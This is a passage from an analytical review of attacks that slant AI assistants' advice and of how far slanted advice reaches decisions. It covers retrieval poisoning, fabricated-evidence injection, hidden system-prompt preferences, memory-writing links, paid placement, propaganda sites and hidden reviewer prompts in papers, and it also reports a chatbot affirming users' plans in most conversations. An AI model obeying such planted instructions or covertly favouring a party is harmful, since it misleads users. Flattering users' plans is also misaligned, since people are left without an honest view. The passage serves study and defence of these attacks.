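Stance poisoning may not look like an attack. Yang, Dong and colleagues used model-written documents that argued for only one side of a question. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents and, after settling their disagreements, judged that all 252 made verifiable claims supported by their sources. A trade association that published only favourable findings would produce similar documents.

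The test covered 210 questions on 42 controversial topics. A separate model, GPT-5 mini, labelled each answer as supportive (+1), neutral (0) or opposed (−1). The stance score is the average over the set Q of questions with a usable answer:

$$s = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} v(a_q), \qquad v(a_q)\in\{+1,0,-1\}$$

A score of +0.37 means that supportive answers outnumber opposed ones by 37 percentage points. With an unpoisoned store, Claude Opus 4.8 scored +0.043. Two supportive documents per topic raised this to +0.115, and seven raised it to +0.373. Two opposing documents lowered it to −0.129, and seven lowered it to −0.325. With seven documents, the other four models also moved in the intended direction, scoring between +0.32 and +0.50 when the documents were supportive and between −0.10 and −0.42 when they were opposing. Gemma was the only one that hardly moved towards opposition.

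Seven documents made up 18.9% of the store's debate documents on an average topic, but all the supportive documents together were about 0.6% of the whole store. The search returned a disproportionate number of them. Of the five passages that reached the model, an average of 1.7, or about 35%, were injected.

These results are the most relevant to current assistants because the models are much more capable than the ones in the FlippedRAG and DiscourseFlip tests. However, the models had instructions to use only the retrieved documents and not to refuse on the grounds that the evidence was limited. The stance of an assistant that also draws on its own knowledge might shift less.

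*Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) found the same kind of effect in models that make decisions. Usman showed each model two mirrored sets of five ordinary documents about remote work and measured how much six of its decisions differed between the sets. This difference predicted well how the model would respond to 45 other documents. In one susceptible model, selecting one-sided documents caused the shift, while reordering the same documents did not. That fits how FlippedRAG works, since rank matters mainly because it determines which pages the model reads. But three deployed versions of OpenAI's Codex agent showed no individually significant effect with the full set of documents, so some commercial systems may be fairly resistant. The study covers a single invented setting, so it is hard to generalise about either susceptibility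 or resistance.

### Fabricated evidence

Ghostwriter starts with a bare claim, such as that one brand is best. A small model rewrites it to resemble a research finding, with invented statistics, case studies and authoritative phrasing. The attacker then adds an instruction that tells the target model to rely on this material for questions about the topic and to answer other questions normally. Because the attack combines invented evidence with an instruction, its scores don't measure the effect of the invented evidence alone.

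Yang, Liu and colleagues tested 729 misleading statements about social groups, brands, politics, medicine and personal wellbeing. GPT-4o rated how strongly each answer supported the statement, from 1 to 10. On a small sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of 20 people (correlation 0.955). The table shows the lowest and highest average rating among GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 for direct questions, using the stronger of two rewriting models.

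| Type of claim | No attack | Ghostwriter |
|---|---|---|
| Brands | 2.3 to 2.6 | 9.5 |
| Politics | 1.4 to 1.5 | 8.2 to 9.4 |
| Medicine | 2.1 to 3.1 | 8.9 to 9.1 |

For commercial claims, the invented research added little. When Yang, Liu and colleagues delivered text from PoisonedRAG through the same channel, brand claims still scored 8.2, against 9.0 to 9.5 for Ghostwriter, so a supplier of pumps probably doesn't need fake studies. Ghostwriter's rewriting made a big difference on subjects where developers train models to be careful. On gender stereotypes, PoisonedRAG's text scored 2.3 and Ghostwriter's scored 7.8 to 8.8.

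Newer models with separate screening programs resisted the attack somewhat better. GPT-5.4 still strongly supported the planted claim in 23 or 27 of 33 tests, depending on the rewriting model, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 22 or 28. When the attack failed, it was almost always because the screening program had blocked the input. These programs look for harmful content, so they are unlikely to block a claim about repair times.

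Ghostwriter also changes how the answer presents the claim. On 20 sampled topics, the attacked model attributed the material to an outside source in 5% of answers, compared with 70% for PoisonedRAG. It added its own supporting arguments in 65% of answers, compared with none for PoisonedRAG. A manager who sees "according to supplier B" can discount what follows, but she has no such cue when the assistant presents the argument as its own analysis.

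### The operator's instructions

The system prompt is the simplest place to put a preference. The operator can write it in plain language, and it applies to every conversation from then on. The operator doesn't have to plant pages and hope the retriever selects them, or guess how the manager will word a question. The preference is also easy to remove before an inspection.

Yang, Liu and colleagues tried 20 of their statements on nine platforms. Depending on the platform, they used the system prompt, used a connected tool, or altered text on its way from the user to the model. All 20 worked on eight platforms, including custom assistants in OpenAI's GPT Store and on Poe, which hosts assistants made by its users. Only 11 worked on Character.AI, because it limits the length of the system prompt. They met no other obstacle, and the limit matters little for a simple preference. An insider can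 do the same, as an employee did at Elon Musk's company xAI in May 2025.

Users can do little about hidden instructions that slant an assistant's advice. Yang, Liu and colleagues found that adding a warning to the user's message failed and that strengthening the system prompt helped only slightly. When they asked the models to reveal their hidden text, DeepSeek and Claude repeated some of it, while GPT-4o refused every time. Many operators want their assistants to keep instructions confidential for ordinary commercial reasons, and the same confidentiality protects operators who slant the advice.

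### Citizens who write to the model

In some systems, one user's text becomes part of the advice that others receive. Researchers have started to use language models to draft statements that groups of citizens can agree on. In a British experiment in 2023, groups of about five people wrote opinions on policy questions and a model drafted a joint statement. Participants preferred the model's drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time. But all the opinions go into the model's input, so a participant can write to the model instead of to the other citizens. This is prompt injection, in which material that a system should treat as content contains instructions.

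Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, replaced one opinion in each group with an injected text. They used 62 of the British policy questions and three small models, and checked whether the draft's stance (for, against or ambiguous) changed. The drafts were fairly stable when the group clearly leaned one way and changed much more often when opinion was evenly divided. The attacks on the pump offers also worked best when the choice was close.

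Direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible changed more drafts than emotional appeals or invented statistics, but the margins of error were wide. It seems more likely that the models were following instructions, since an order isn't an argument, but Gudiño and colleagues conclude that rational-sounding arguments work better.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of injection. Each attack also removed a real opinion, and in a group of five, replacing one opponent with an enthusiastic supporter should change even an accurate summary. Comparing the injected texts with ordinary opinions on the same side would separate the effect of injection from the effect of changing the group's opinions.

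Gudiño and colleagues' defence has three parts. A detector deletes suspected injections, a second program reduces each remaining opinion to a position and a list of reasons, and further training teaches the drafting model to follow the group's average position. The detector flagged 99.3% of the injected texts and none of the real opinions, but the injected texts followed a few known patterns, and a determined attacker would try others. Without the training, the first two parts gave inconsistent gains and sometimes made things worse. With it, attacks that pushed against a group's clear lean no longer changed any drafts.

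The drawback is that the defended system can give citizens a wrong summary even when there is no attack. In such cases, it changed the draft's position up to 20% of the time for most groups, and 55% to 80% of the time for groups that leaned moderately against the proposal. It also still gave a clear yes or no for some evenly divided groups.

### Defences for retrieval and their costs

The retrieval defences and the check for Ghostwriter vary widely in what they recover.

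| Defence | Attack | Effect without it | Effect with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing the question before the search | FlippedRAG | 63.3% of answers changed | 40.0% | An extra step for every question |
| Paraphrasing the question before the search | DiscourseFlip | 19.1% average shift | 14.6% | An extra step for every question |
| Answering from each passage separately, then combining | FlippedRAG | 63.3% (support), 53.3% (opposition) | 40.0%, 46.7% | A model call for every passage |
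| Ranking passages lower if they resemble few others | DiscourseFlip | 42.6% average shift | 30.7% | A larger set of passages to compare |
| Balancing the evidence, plus an instruction | Stance poisoning | +0.373, −0.325 | +0.024, +0.019 | 0.09 seconds on a graphics processor |
| Checking finished answers | Ghostwriter | No answers flagged | 80.5% flagged | 0.45 seconds, and 1.4% of honest answers flagged |

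Filtering works better against clumsy attacks than subtle ones. Chen and colleagues ran a spam detector over the planted pages. At a setting that discarded 2% of clean pages, it caught 88.8% of PoisonedRAG's pages but only 9.0% of FlippedRAG's. A stricter setting caught 24.8% of FlippedRAG's pages but discarded 7.2% of clean ones. Filters that look for unnatural text did no better against FlippedRAG or DiscourseFlip, whose pages read much like normal writing. There is no obvious reason why either kind of filter would reject a well-written, accurate page that argues for one side.

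Paraphrasing helps against FlippedRAG because the attack tunes its added phrase to particular wording. It helps less against DiscourseFlip, whose pages already cover many questions and wordings. Answering from each passage separately stops a single bad page from dominating, but if most of the pages lean the same way, the combined answer keeps that slant. Gong and colleagues therefore left this defence out of their tests. They did test an instruction to stay neutral on the main topic. With that instruction, about 45% of DiscourseFlip's average shift remained, since many of the affected questions never mention that topic.

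Evidence balancing gave the best results. Yang, Dong and colleagues trained a small classifier to label each retrieved passage as supporting, opposing or neutral. The system gives the model two supporting passages, two opposing and one neutral, taken from the top 20 results, or from as far down as rank 50 if a category runs short. The model also gets a short instruction saying that its sources may be unbalanced. Most of the improvement came from the balancing. With seven supportive documents per topic, the instruction alone reduced the score from +0.373 to +0.256, balancing alone reduced it to +0.153, and the two together reduced it to +0.024.

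Choosing varied passages does not ensure a balance of views, because five differently worded passages can all argue for the same side. A standard method that avoids passages with similar content let in slightly fewer poisoned documents than balancing did, but with opposing documents its score was −0.148, compared with +0.038 for balancing.

Balancing had little downside in these tests. Classifying 20 passages took about 1.5% of the time needed to write the answer, or 16% on an ordinary processor. On an unpoisoned store, ratings for accuracy and support from sources hardly changed, and coverage of the arguments rose by half a point on a five-point scale. With only two poisoned documents per topic, though, the improvement from balancing was not statistically significant.

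The larger problem is that all the test questions were controversial. A fixed quota makes sense when both sides have good arguments, but on a question with a well-supported answer it would promote weak passages just to fill the quota. If pump B really is more reliable, two passages in favour of A could mislead the manager. An attacker who learned the rule could also publish feeble objections to B, which would fill the opposing places and make B look good. The experiment didn't test this attack, as its injected documents were plainly one-sided.

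Usman found that a warning about provenance, meaning where a passage comes from, did not reliably reduce the effect of one-sided documents. One possible reason is that the model still has the same passages and nothing from the other side. Provenance might help more if the software used it to select passages, for example by counting all of B's pages as one source.

The check on finished answers uses an open safety model, gpt-oss-safeguard, with rules that Yang, Liu and colleagues wrote for Ghostwriter. Its false alarm rate is 1.4%. If only one answer in 1,000 is slanted, the check would raise about 17 false alarms for each slanted answer it caught, and someone would have to read them all.

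## Attempts to slant AI answers outside the laboratory

Companies, governments and at least one insider have tried to change what popular chatbots tell people. Most used simple methods such as web pages and hidden instructions, and none of the cases below involved bit flips. Some of these attempts changed the chatbots' answers, but nobody has shown that any of them changed a person's decision.

### Links that write to an assistant's memory

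Many assistants store facts about their users, such as a preference for short answers, and use them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to add to this memory through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant treats the prompt as if the user had typed it.

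Microsoft's researchers looked at links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools that generate the buttons make the method easy to copy.

These figures are counts of attempts. Microsoft didn't report how many people clicked, how often an assistant stored the instruction, or how much later answers changed. It wrote only that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier problems in its own assistant, Copilot. Most of the prompts are fairly mild. Of six typical ones Microsoft printed, five are instructions to treat a website as a good source, and only one promotes a service directly. The most aggressive prompts, though, contain a whole sales pitch for the assistant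 to remember.

Microsoft opens with a hypothetical finance chief who spends millions on a cloud supplier because a poisoned assistant recommended it. It then writes "This isn't a thought experiment". The prompts are real, but the purchase and the supplier are invented, and Microsoft describes no real buyer who was misled.

### Web pages written for chatbots

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, tested a claim he had heard that one blog post could change what chatbots tell other people. As he explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he wrote on his own little-read website that competitive hot-dog eating was popular among technology journalists, cited an invented contest in South Dakota, and put himself in first place. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reported that less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app, the AI answers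 above Google's search results and ChatGPT were all repeating the claim. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. Gizmodo's *You Can Hack ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* describes how Google's answer later changed to say that no prominent technology journalists are known for competitive hot-dog eating.

Germain's page had no competition because nobody else had written about the question he picked. China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, ran a harder test for its consumer-rights show in March 2026. An industry insider made up a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, and used software to write more than a dozen promotional articles about it. He then added 11 more, including expert reviews and industry rankings. When reporters asked AI models to recommend a wristband, at least two listed the Apollo-9 among their top picks, according to Search Engine Journal's *China Wrote The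 First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*. The Star's *When 'poisoned' AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that some users still got the recommendation a day after the broadcast, though most chatbots soon corrected it.

Many real wristbands exist, so the planted articles had to compete with genuine articles. But "at least two" models does not give a success rate, and television producers have little reason to show failed attempts.

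### Paid placement in chatbot answers

The business that CCTV exposed is called generative engine optimisation (GEO), after search engine optimisation, the older practice of getting web pages to the top of search results. Some of it is ordinary marketing. Three-month packages on Chinese shopping sites cost from 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765), according to China Media Project (2026). One provider claimed to have served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a place in the top three on any AI platform.

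The Star describes a case that closely resembles the choice between two pump suppliers. A boiler manufacturer in Qingdao bought a six-month package from a vendor that used AI to write articles around the target phrases and posted them from thousands of accounts. During those six months, the manufacturer came first when people asked several assistants to recommend boiler brands. The Star doesn't report the company's earlier ranking or its sales, so we can't tell how much the package changed the answers or whether anyone bought a boiler because of it.

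Vendors also sell to companies that want to influence investors. A GEO executive describes the service in Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026). Before an earnings release, the vendor asks chatbots the questions that investors are likely to ask, writes material that supports the client's version, and posts it on sites the chatbots use as sources. Some clients pay to bury bad news, others to spread damaging information about competitors. The service costs roughly 50,000 yuan a quarter, and vendors guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask about the earnings will see the tailored version. Vendors can't confirm that figure because they can't see investors' conversations. At best, they can put their own test questions to the chatbots and count how many answers give the client's version.

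Chinese regulators have fined at least two vendors 50,000 yuan each, according to ITHome's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026). The Shenzhen vendor had tested chatbots to learn which content they were more likely to use, then posted made-up industry ratings on several social platforms. The Beijing vendor had made up figures about itself, including a 49% market share. Each fine is about what the earnings service costs for a quarter.

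The fines don't prove that any chatbot's answer changed. Chen and Zhu (2026), competition-law scholars at Nankai University, explain in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that an authority can punish false advertising without showing that an AI model cited it or that a consumer believed it. Proving that a vendor disrupted the chatbot itself takes much more evidence.

The size of this business is uncertain. The research firm iiMedia valued the Chinese market at almost 35 billion yuan in 2025, while another firm, Analysys, put it at about 250 million, according to MGR Online's *แฉขบวนการ ‘วางยา AI’ ในจีน! ใช้รีวิวปลอมปั่นแบรนด์กำมะลอติดอันดับแชตบอต*. The first estimate is about 140 times the second, so the two firms are probably measuring different things.

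### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced it to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month.

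Because so few people read the sites, the American Sunlight Project suspected that they were meant for AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". The project wrote only of a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, stated the intent as fact in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Its most direct evidence is a speech by John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that such material could "change worldwide AI". NewsGuard cites no similar statement from the people who run the network.

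NewsGuard also tested whether chatbots repeated the network's false claims. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran a similar test a month later and got a very different result (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Harvard Misinformation Review, 2025).

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in 3 ways | 13 prompts, each entered 8 times per chatbot |
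| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated the false claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to a Pravda site | 12.4% | 8% |

The two tests' results differ much less on links than on repeated claims, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in their prompts and scoring. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were written as if by a "malign actor" trying to produce misinformation, and another third assumed that the claim was true. NewsGuard also counted an answer that repeated the claim as misinformation even if it included a warning. The remaining third of the prompts were innocent questions, which are closer to what an official would ask to find out what happened in Ukraine, but NewsGuard published no separate figure for those.

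NewsGuard's test also had no comparison group. Russian state media spread the same claims, so a chatbot could have picked them up without the network. While 151 answers repeated a claim, only 56 linked to a Pravda site. At least 95 answers therefore repeated a claim without linking to one, though two of the chatbots never show their sources.

The Harvard study also has weaknesses. Repeating each prompt eight times shows how much the answers vary, but 13 prompts is still a narrow sample. Five of those prompts came from NewsGuard's report, and the researchers ran the test on a single day in April 2025, more than six weeks after the report came out, so the companies had time to fix the problem. In a commentary published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), the writer retried two of NewsGuard's prompts, and ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both claims. That retest came later still,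 when the companies had had even more time.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to "data voids", topics that reliable sources barely cover. All 34 answers with a Pravda link came from narrow prompts, 14 from NewsGuard's questions and 20 from prompts that closely matched Pravda stories. Prompts about claims that major news outlets had widely debunked produced no Pravda links. The researchers argue that successful grooming would show up across all kinds of questions. They add that the Pravda network copies material in bulk, whereas someone trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure stories.

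I think the two explanations are compatible. A planted page gets into an answer by outranking other pages. This is easiest where there are few of them, so grooming through web search should work best on these narrow questions. A network that publishes millions of articles will also fill some gaps without aiming at them. Lawfare likewise argues that both gaps and deliberate grooming play a part.

Alyukov and colleagues are probably right that the risk to an ordinary user is small, because the user has to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards have to fail. Only four of the 416 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, while about ten presented Pravda's stories as one side of "conflicting reports".

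### Propaganda in the training data

The Pravda network could also influence chatbots through their training data. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and found 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The lab concludes that this will "almost certainly" skew future answers on Russian foreign policy.

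That seems too confident. The archive adds about 2 billion pages a month, so 40,000 is 0.002% of a single month's collection. Zhang and colleagues used 0.1% in their pre-training experiments. The share on a narrow subject would be higher, but nobody has measured whether it is high enough. DFRLab and Caixin Global also rely on the finding that 250 documents can poison a model, but that finding is about backdoors with a rare trigger.

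DFRLab couldn't test directly for Pravda material in the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab instead gave it the first sentence of older propaganda articles and checked whether the model wrote the rest. The model reproduced an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about American "biolabs" in Ukraine almost word for word. It reproduced nothing from Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. A text's presence in the archive therefore doesn't guarantee that a model learns it. A model that can recite an article also won't necessarily endorse it when someone asks about the subject. Some developers remove the material before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose makers excluded the Pravda domains.

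### Government contracts and censorship

Governments can also hire firms to influence chatbots openly. US law requires firms that campaign for foreign governments to register, and in September 2025 the American firm Clock Tower X disclosed a $6 million contract for work on behalf of Israel. Most of the contract concerned social media, but it also included websites and content meant to affect how GPT models frame their answers. This is much stronger evidence of intent than exists for the Pravda network, because the client paid for the work and the firm described it. The contract doesn't show whether the work changed the models' answers, and nobody has published a comparison of the answers before and after.

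A state that controls what people write in a language may be able to slant AI answers without hiring a contractor. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. The likely cause is censorship of the Chinese text the models trained on.

Beijing has more direct control over Chinese chatbots. *Controlling information in the age of AI* recounts that researchers twice asked DeepSeek why China had imprisoned the journalist Zhang Zhan. The two answers were nearly identical, praised China's "independent judiciary" and never named her. This slant comes from the operator rather than an outsider, and repeating the question was enough to expose it.

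### The change to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. In some replies it wrote that its creators had instructed it to treat the claim as real. According to xAI, someone, whom it did not name, had made an unauthorised change to the reply bot's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, telling Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change had bypassed its review process and broken its policies. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and monitor the answers around the clock.

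The account comes from the company, and no outsider has confirmed it. The users' discovery is easier to verify because Grok's replies on X are public. Users noticed quickly because the instruction affected answers about subjects unrelated to South Africa. An instruction limited to questions about South African land policy would have drawn far less attention, and so would the same change in an assistant whose conversations are private.

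A few months earlier, in February 2025, users reading Grok's system prompt had found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without approval. Most operators keep their system prompts hidden, so users can't check them in this way.

### Instructions hidden in scientific papers

Journals and conferences ask other scientists to review a paper before accepting it. Some reviewers give the paper to a language model and base their review on what it writes, even where the rules forbid this. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that 17 papers on a public preprint server contained hidden instructions for such models, for example to give only a positive review. The papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions were in white or tiny letters so that human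 readers would miss them but a model would still read them.

Here the slanted advice passes through two people, a reviewer who adopts some of the model's favourable assessment and an editor who weighs that review against the others. An editor with one inflated review and two honest ones might still reject the paper. Nikkei's reporting established that the instructions existed, but not that they had changed a review or got a paper accepted. One known effect was to harm a paper's chances of publication. A co-author at the South Korean university KAIST said that his paper, due to appear at a major conference, would be withdrawn.

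Some authors defended the instructions as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. But a trap should make the model do something recognisable, such as include an odd phrase, whereas an instruction to write only praise mostly helps the author.

### Why a successful attempt would be hard to find

Almost all of these cases were easy to discover. Microsoft could read the instructions in the links, Germain and CCTV announced what they had done, and Grok raised its new subject in unrelated conversations. The known cases are therefore probably cruder than any unknown ones, though we can't infer from this how many unknown ones exist.

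Suppose an insider makes the purchasing manager's assistant recommend supplier B in 60% of close comparisons instead of 50%. An investigator would need about 400 answers from before the change and 400 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Few firms would have saved the earlier answers, because they wouldn't have known an attack was coming. Even with both sets, the investigator would have to rule out an ordinary model update as the cause.

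Chen and Zhu recommend combining that kind of repeated testing with vendors' publishing records and unusual patterns in the sources that chatbots cite. This evidence could connect a campaign to a change in the answers, but connecting the answers to a purchase is even harder. The manager may have deleted the conversation, and her file would probably record a sensible reason for choosing B, such as its faster repairs.

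## How much of a change in advice reaches the decision

The best estimate so far of how much a change in advice affects decisions comes from a study of pension savings, where about 37% of the difference between two AI recommendations showed up in people's final choices. In a second study, people who discussed a donation with a chatbot gave about as much as people who discussed it with nobody. Neither study used an adviser that someone had secretly slanted.

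### Weight of advice and pass-through

Researchers who study advice usually ask a person for an estimate, show them an adviser's estimate and let them revise their own. The weight of advice is the distance the person moves, as a fraction of the distance to the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

Suppose the purchasing manager expects supplier A's pumps to cost £100,000 a year in repairs, the assistant estimates £140,000, and she settles on £115,000. She moved £15,000 of the £40,000 between her estimate and the assistant's, so the weight of advice is 0.375. A weight of 0 means she ignored the assistant, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its figure.

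People usually stay closer to their own estimate than to an adviser's. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

These averages combine cases where people decline advice, adopt it outright or compromise. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues separated these responses in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, using more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies more people declined the advice than compromised. Full adoption was fairly rare.

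The figure also depends on how researchers calculate it. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, asked 69 people to forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a city grant programme. The advice was a preset number labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. Averaging the weights person by person gave 0.38 for the city's AI, 0.41 for the personal assistant and 0.44 for the human expert. Fitting a single line through all the forecasts gave 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, which moves the city's AI from lowest to highest. The fitted line counts a forecast more heavily when the advice was far from the person's own estimate, so people in this study may have moved proportionally further towards distant advice. The sample is too small to rank the sources reliably.

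The weight of advice also answers a slightly different question from the one that matters for hijacking. It compares a person before and after advice, and people who get a second look at a problem may change their minds anyway. Pass-through compares decisions after slanted advice with decisions after honest advice, as a fraction of the difference in the advice:

$$\text{pass-through} = \frac{\bar D_S - \bar D_H}{A_S - A_H}$$

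Here A_S and A_H are the slanted and honest advice, and D̄_S and D̄_H are the average final decisions of the people who received each. If the honest assistant estimates 100 and the slanted one 80, and their groups' final decisions average 100 and 92.6 respectively, the pass-through is 7.4/20, or 37%.

The formula works only if the two groups would otherwise have decided alike. Experimenters arrange this by assigning the advice at random, so that both groups have, on average, the same prior views, knowledge and trust in AI. These cancel out when one average is subtracted from the other, and any remaining difference, apart from chance, comes from the content of the advice. Changing an assistant's stance creates the same situation, since similar people use the same assistant and read answers that lean differently.

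### The pension experiment

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, recruited 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who choose the investments in their own workplace pensions. Each participant divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, using a table of past returns and risks. They could then revise their allocation after seeing a recommendation next to it. A computer simulated how each final portfolio would grow until the participant turned 60, and the result determined a bonus of up to 30,000 won (roughly $20).

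The recommendations came from two OpenAI models current in spring 2024. Choi and colleagues gave both models the same table, asked each one for a recommendation 100 times, and used its most frequent answer. GPT-4 Turbo's portfolio was aggressive, with 30% in the riskiest of the products it chose. GPT-4o's was conservative, with 5% in that product and 40% in the two safest. Choi and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of the two recommendations, with or without a short written rationale. Participants knew that an AI system had made the recommendation, but not which system.

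A portfolio of eleven numbers has no single "final estimate", so Choi and colleagues placed each one on a line between the two recommendations. For a portfolio p, with r^A the aggressive recommendation and r^C the conservative one, the position is

$$a(p) = \frac{(r^A - r^C)\cdot(p - r^C)}{\lVert r^A - r^C\rVert^2}$$

Positions are measured on a scale where 0 is the conservative recommendation and 1 is the aggressive one. The pass-through is the difference between the two groups' average positions. After adjusting for where people started, it was 0.368 (95% confidence interval 0.303 to 0.433).

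The aggressive advice led people to put 13.7 percentage points more of their money into high-risk products, while the recommendations differed by 40 points. Expected annual returns rose by 1.2 points and volatility by 2.1, so people took more risk without getting a detectably better return for it. Choi and colleagues also tested whether people's changes tracked the recommendation they had *not* seen, and found that they did not (0.001, against 0.369 for the one they had seen).

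Most participants (81%) revised their portfolios, and 95% of those who did moved towards the recommendation. Those who revised went about half of the way on average (0.51). The average weight of advice falls to 0.41 if participants who changed nothing are counted as zero. This is slightly higher than the pass-through, as expected if some of the movement would have happened under either recommendation, though the two figures also use different scales.

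Pass-through was 0.324 without the rationale and 0.412 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.179). The experiment was too small to settle whether the rationale matters, since the standard errors are compatible with anything from a slight fall in pass-through to a rise of about 0.2. The rationale was also only a short paragraph on diversification, and a determined persuader might write a more convincing one.

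Overconfidence seems to have protected some participants from the advice. Twenty-seven percent believed that their original portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but only 3% were right. Those who wrongly believed this moved 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. Choi and colleagues asked about the belief only after the decision, so some participants may have adopted it to justify ignoring the advice.

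The 37% figure could be too high or too low for a real attack. Apart from the bonus, the money was imaginary, the advice came only once, and both portfolios were defensible. People with their own pension at stake might check more carefully. But every participant had to commit to an allocation before seeing the advice, which gave them an initial estimate to defend. A manager who asks the assistant before forming a view has no such estimate, and may start from the assistant's figure instead.

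### The donation experiment

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied live conversation instead of a fixed recommendation. Their final sample was 572 people, some of whom served as advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, they talked to ChatGPT-5.5, another participant, or nobody.

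| | Chatbot | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Conversations in which the adviser named an amount | 63.9% | 33.3% | |
| Average amount named | £36.70 | £35.90 | |

None of the differences in donations was statistically significant, although participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations on each scale. So a user's good opinion of an adviser is poor evidence that the adviser changed the user's decision.

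When Maier and colleagues gave the chatbot the decision directly, outside a conversation, it donated the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. Maier and colleagues attribute this difference to the chatbot accommodating the user. It affirmed the user's plan, openly or implicitly, in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers, and it never challenged a plan outright.

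This matters for the evidence on hijacked models because Yan and colleagues measured stance with isolated questions. Their attacked models favoured Coca-Cola when asked about it, but no user had told them they preferred Pepsi. The donation experiment suggests that a strong preference in isolated prompts can shrink a lot once a user has stated a view. It doesn't show that an implanted preference would shrink in the same way, since nobody had tampered with that model. A system prompt that tells the model to keep pushing supplier B would probably withstand a user's disagreement better than a general leaning would. An undecided manager also gives the model no opinion to agree with, so the model may show its full slant to the people whose decisions are easiest to change.

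The donation result doesn't contradict the pension result either. Maier and colleagues didn't vary what the chatbot recommended, so their study has no pass-through figure. The average suggestion was only about £6 above the average donation without advice. If 37% of that gap had passed through in the 64% of conversations that named an amount, donations would have risen by about £1.50. The standard error on the difference between the two groups was £2.90, so the experiment could not have detected a rise that small. The chatbot group gave £4.60 less than the group without advice, which might be chance.

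### Why people discount AI advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to rely less on an algorithm than on a person, even when the algorithm is more accurate. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) describes the best-known version, from a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. A finding that seems to conflict with this is algorithm appreciation, the opposite tendency. Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that people followed identical advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) adds that aversion is often stronger among experts in the subject.

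*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists the usual reasons for discounting an algorithm:

- People expect it to be perfect and forgive its mistakes less readily.
- The task seems subjective or emotional.
- The stakes are high, which raises ethical worries.
- They can't see how it reaches its answer.

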